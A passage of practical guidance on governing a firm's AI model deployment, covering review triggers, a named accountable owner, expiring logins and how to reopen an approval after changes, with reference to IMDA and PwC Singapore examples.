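| Events that reopen the decision | A new tool, plugin, model or data source; a change to the settings, plan or supplier's terms; a new job or group of users; a published attack on this product or a similar one; a leak, near miss or failed check |
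| Who can switch it off | The IT manager or deputy, by disabling the assistant's login |

The owner should be a person, because a committee is unlikely to notice that the supplier has switched on a new tool. IMDA also includes an example from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, in which the owner of each use remains accountable for it while a technical team watches for changes to the model. The person who accepts the remaining risk should have the authority to refuse it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* likewise requires that acceptance before deployment.

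IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions should generally last only for a set time or session. The firm can make the assistant's login expire on the same day as the approval, because an expiry date on paper doesn't switch the assistant off. Then, if everyone forgets the review, the assistant will stop working and somebody will ask why. Reviewing the approval on that date also catches changes that nobody noticed earlier. To notice more of them before then, the IT manager can subscribe to the supplier's update notices and compare the live settings with the saved copy each month.

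The firm can reopen the decision without repeating all the work. A new model calls for new trials and fee questions, but the permission check still holds if the account hasn't changed. A new tool may add a way in or out, so the firm has to list the routes again. If someone connects the accounting system, a theft could cost more, and the old evidence may no longer be enough even though every test result is still valid.

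The firm should also keep its records of the systems it rejected. Without them, it couldn't work out how common a reassuring feature is among unsafe systems, and it would have to base its next estimate on another guess.
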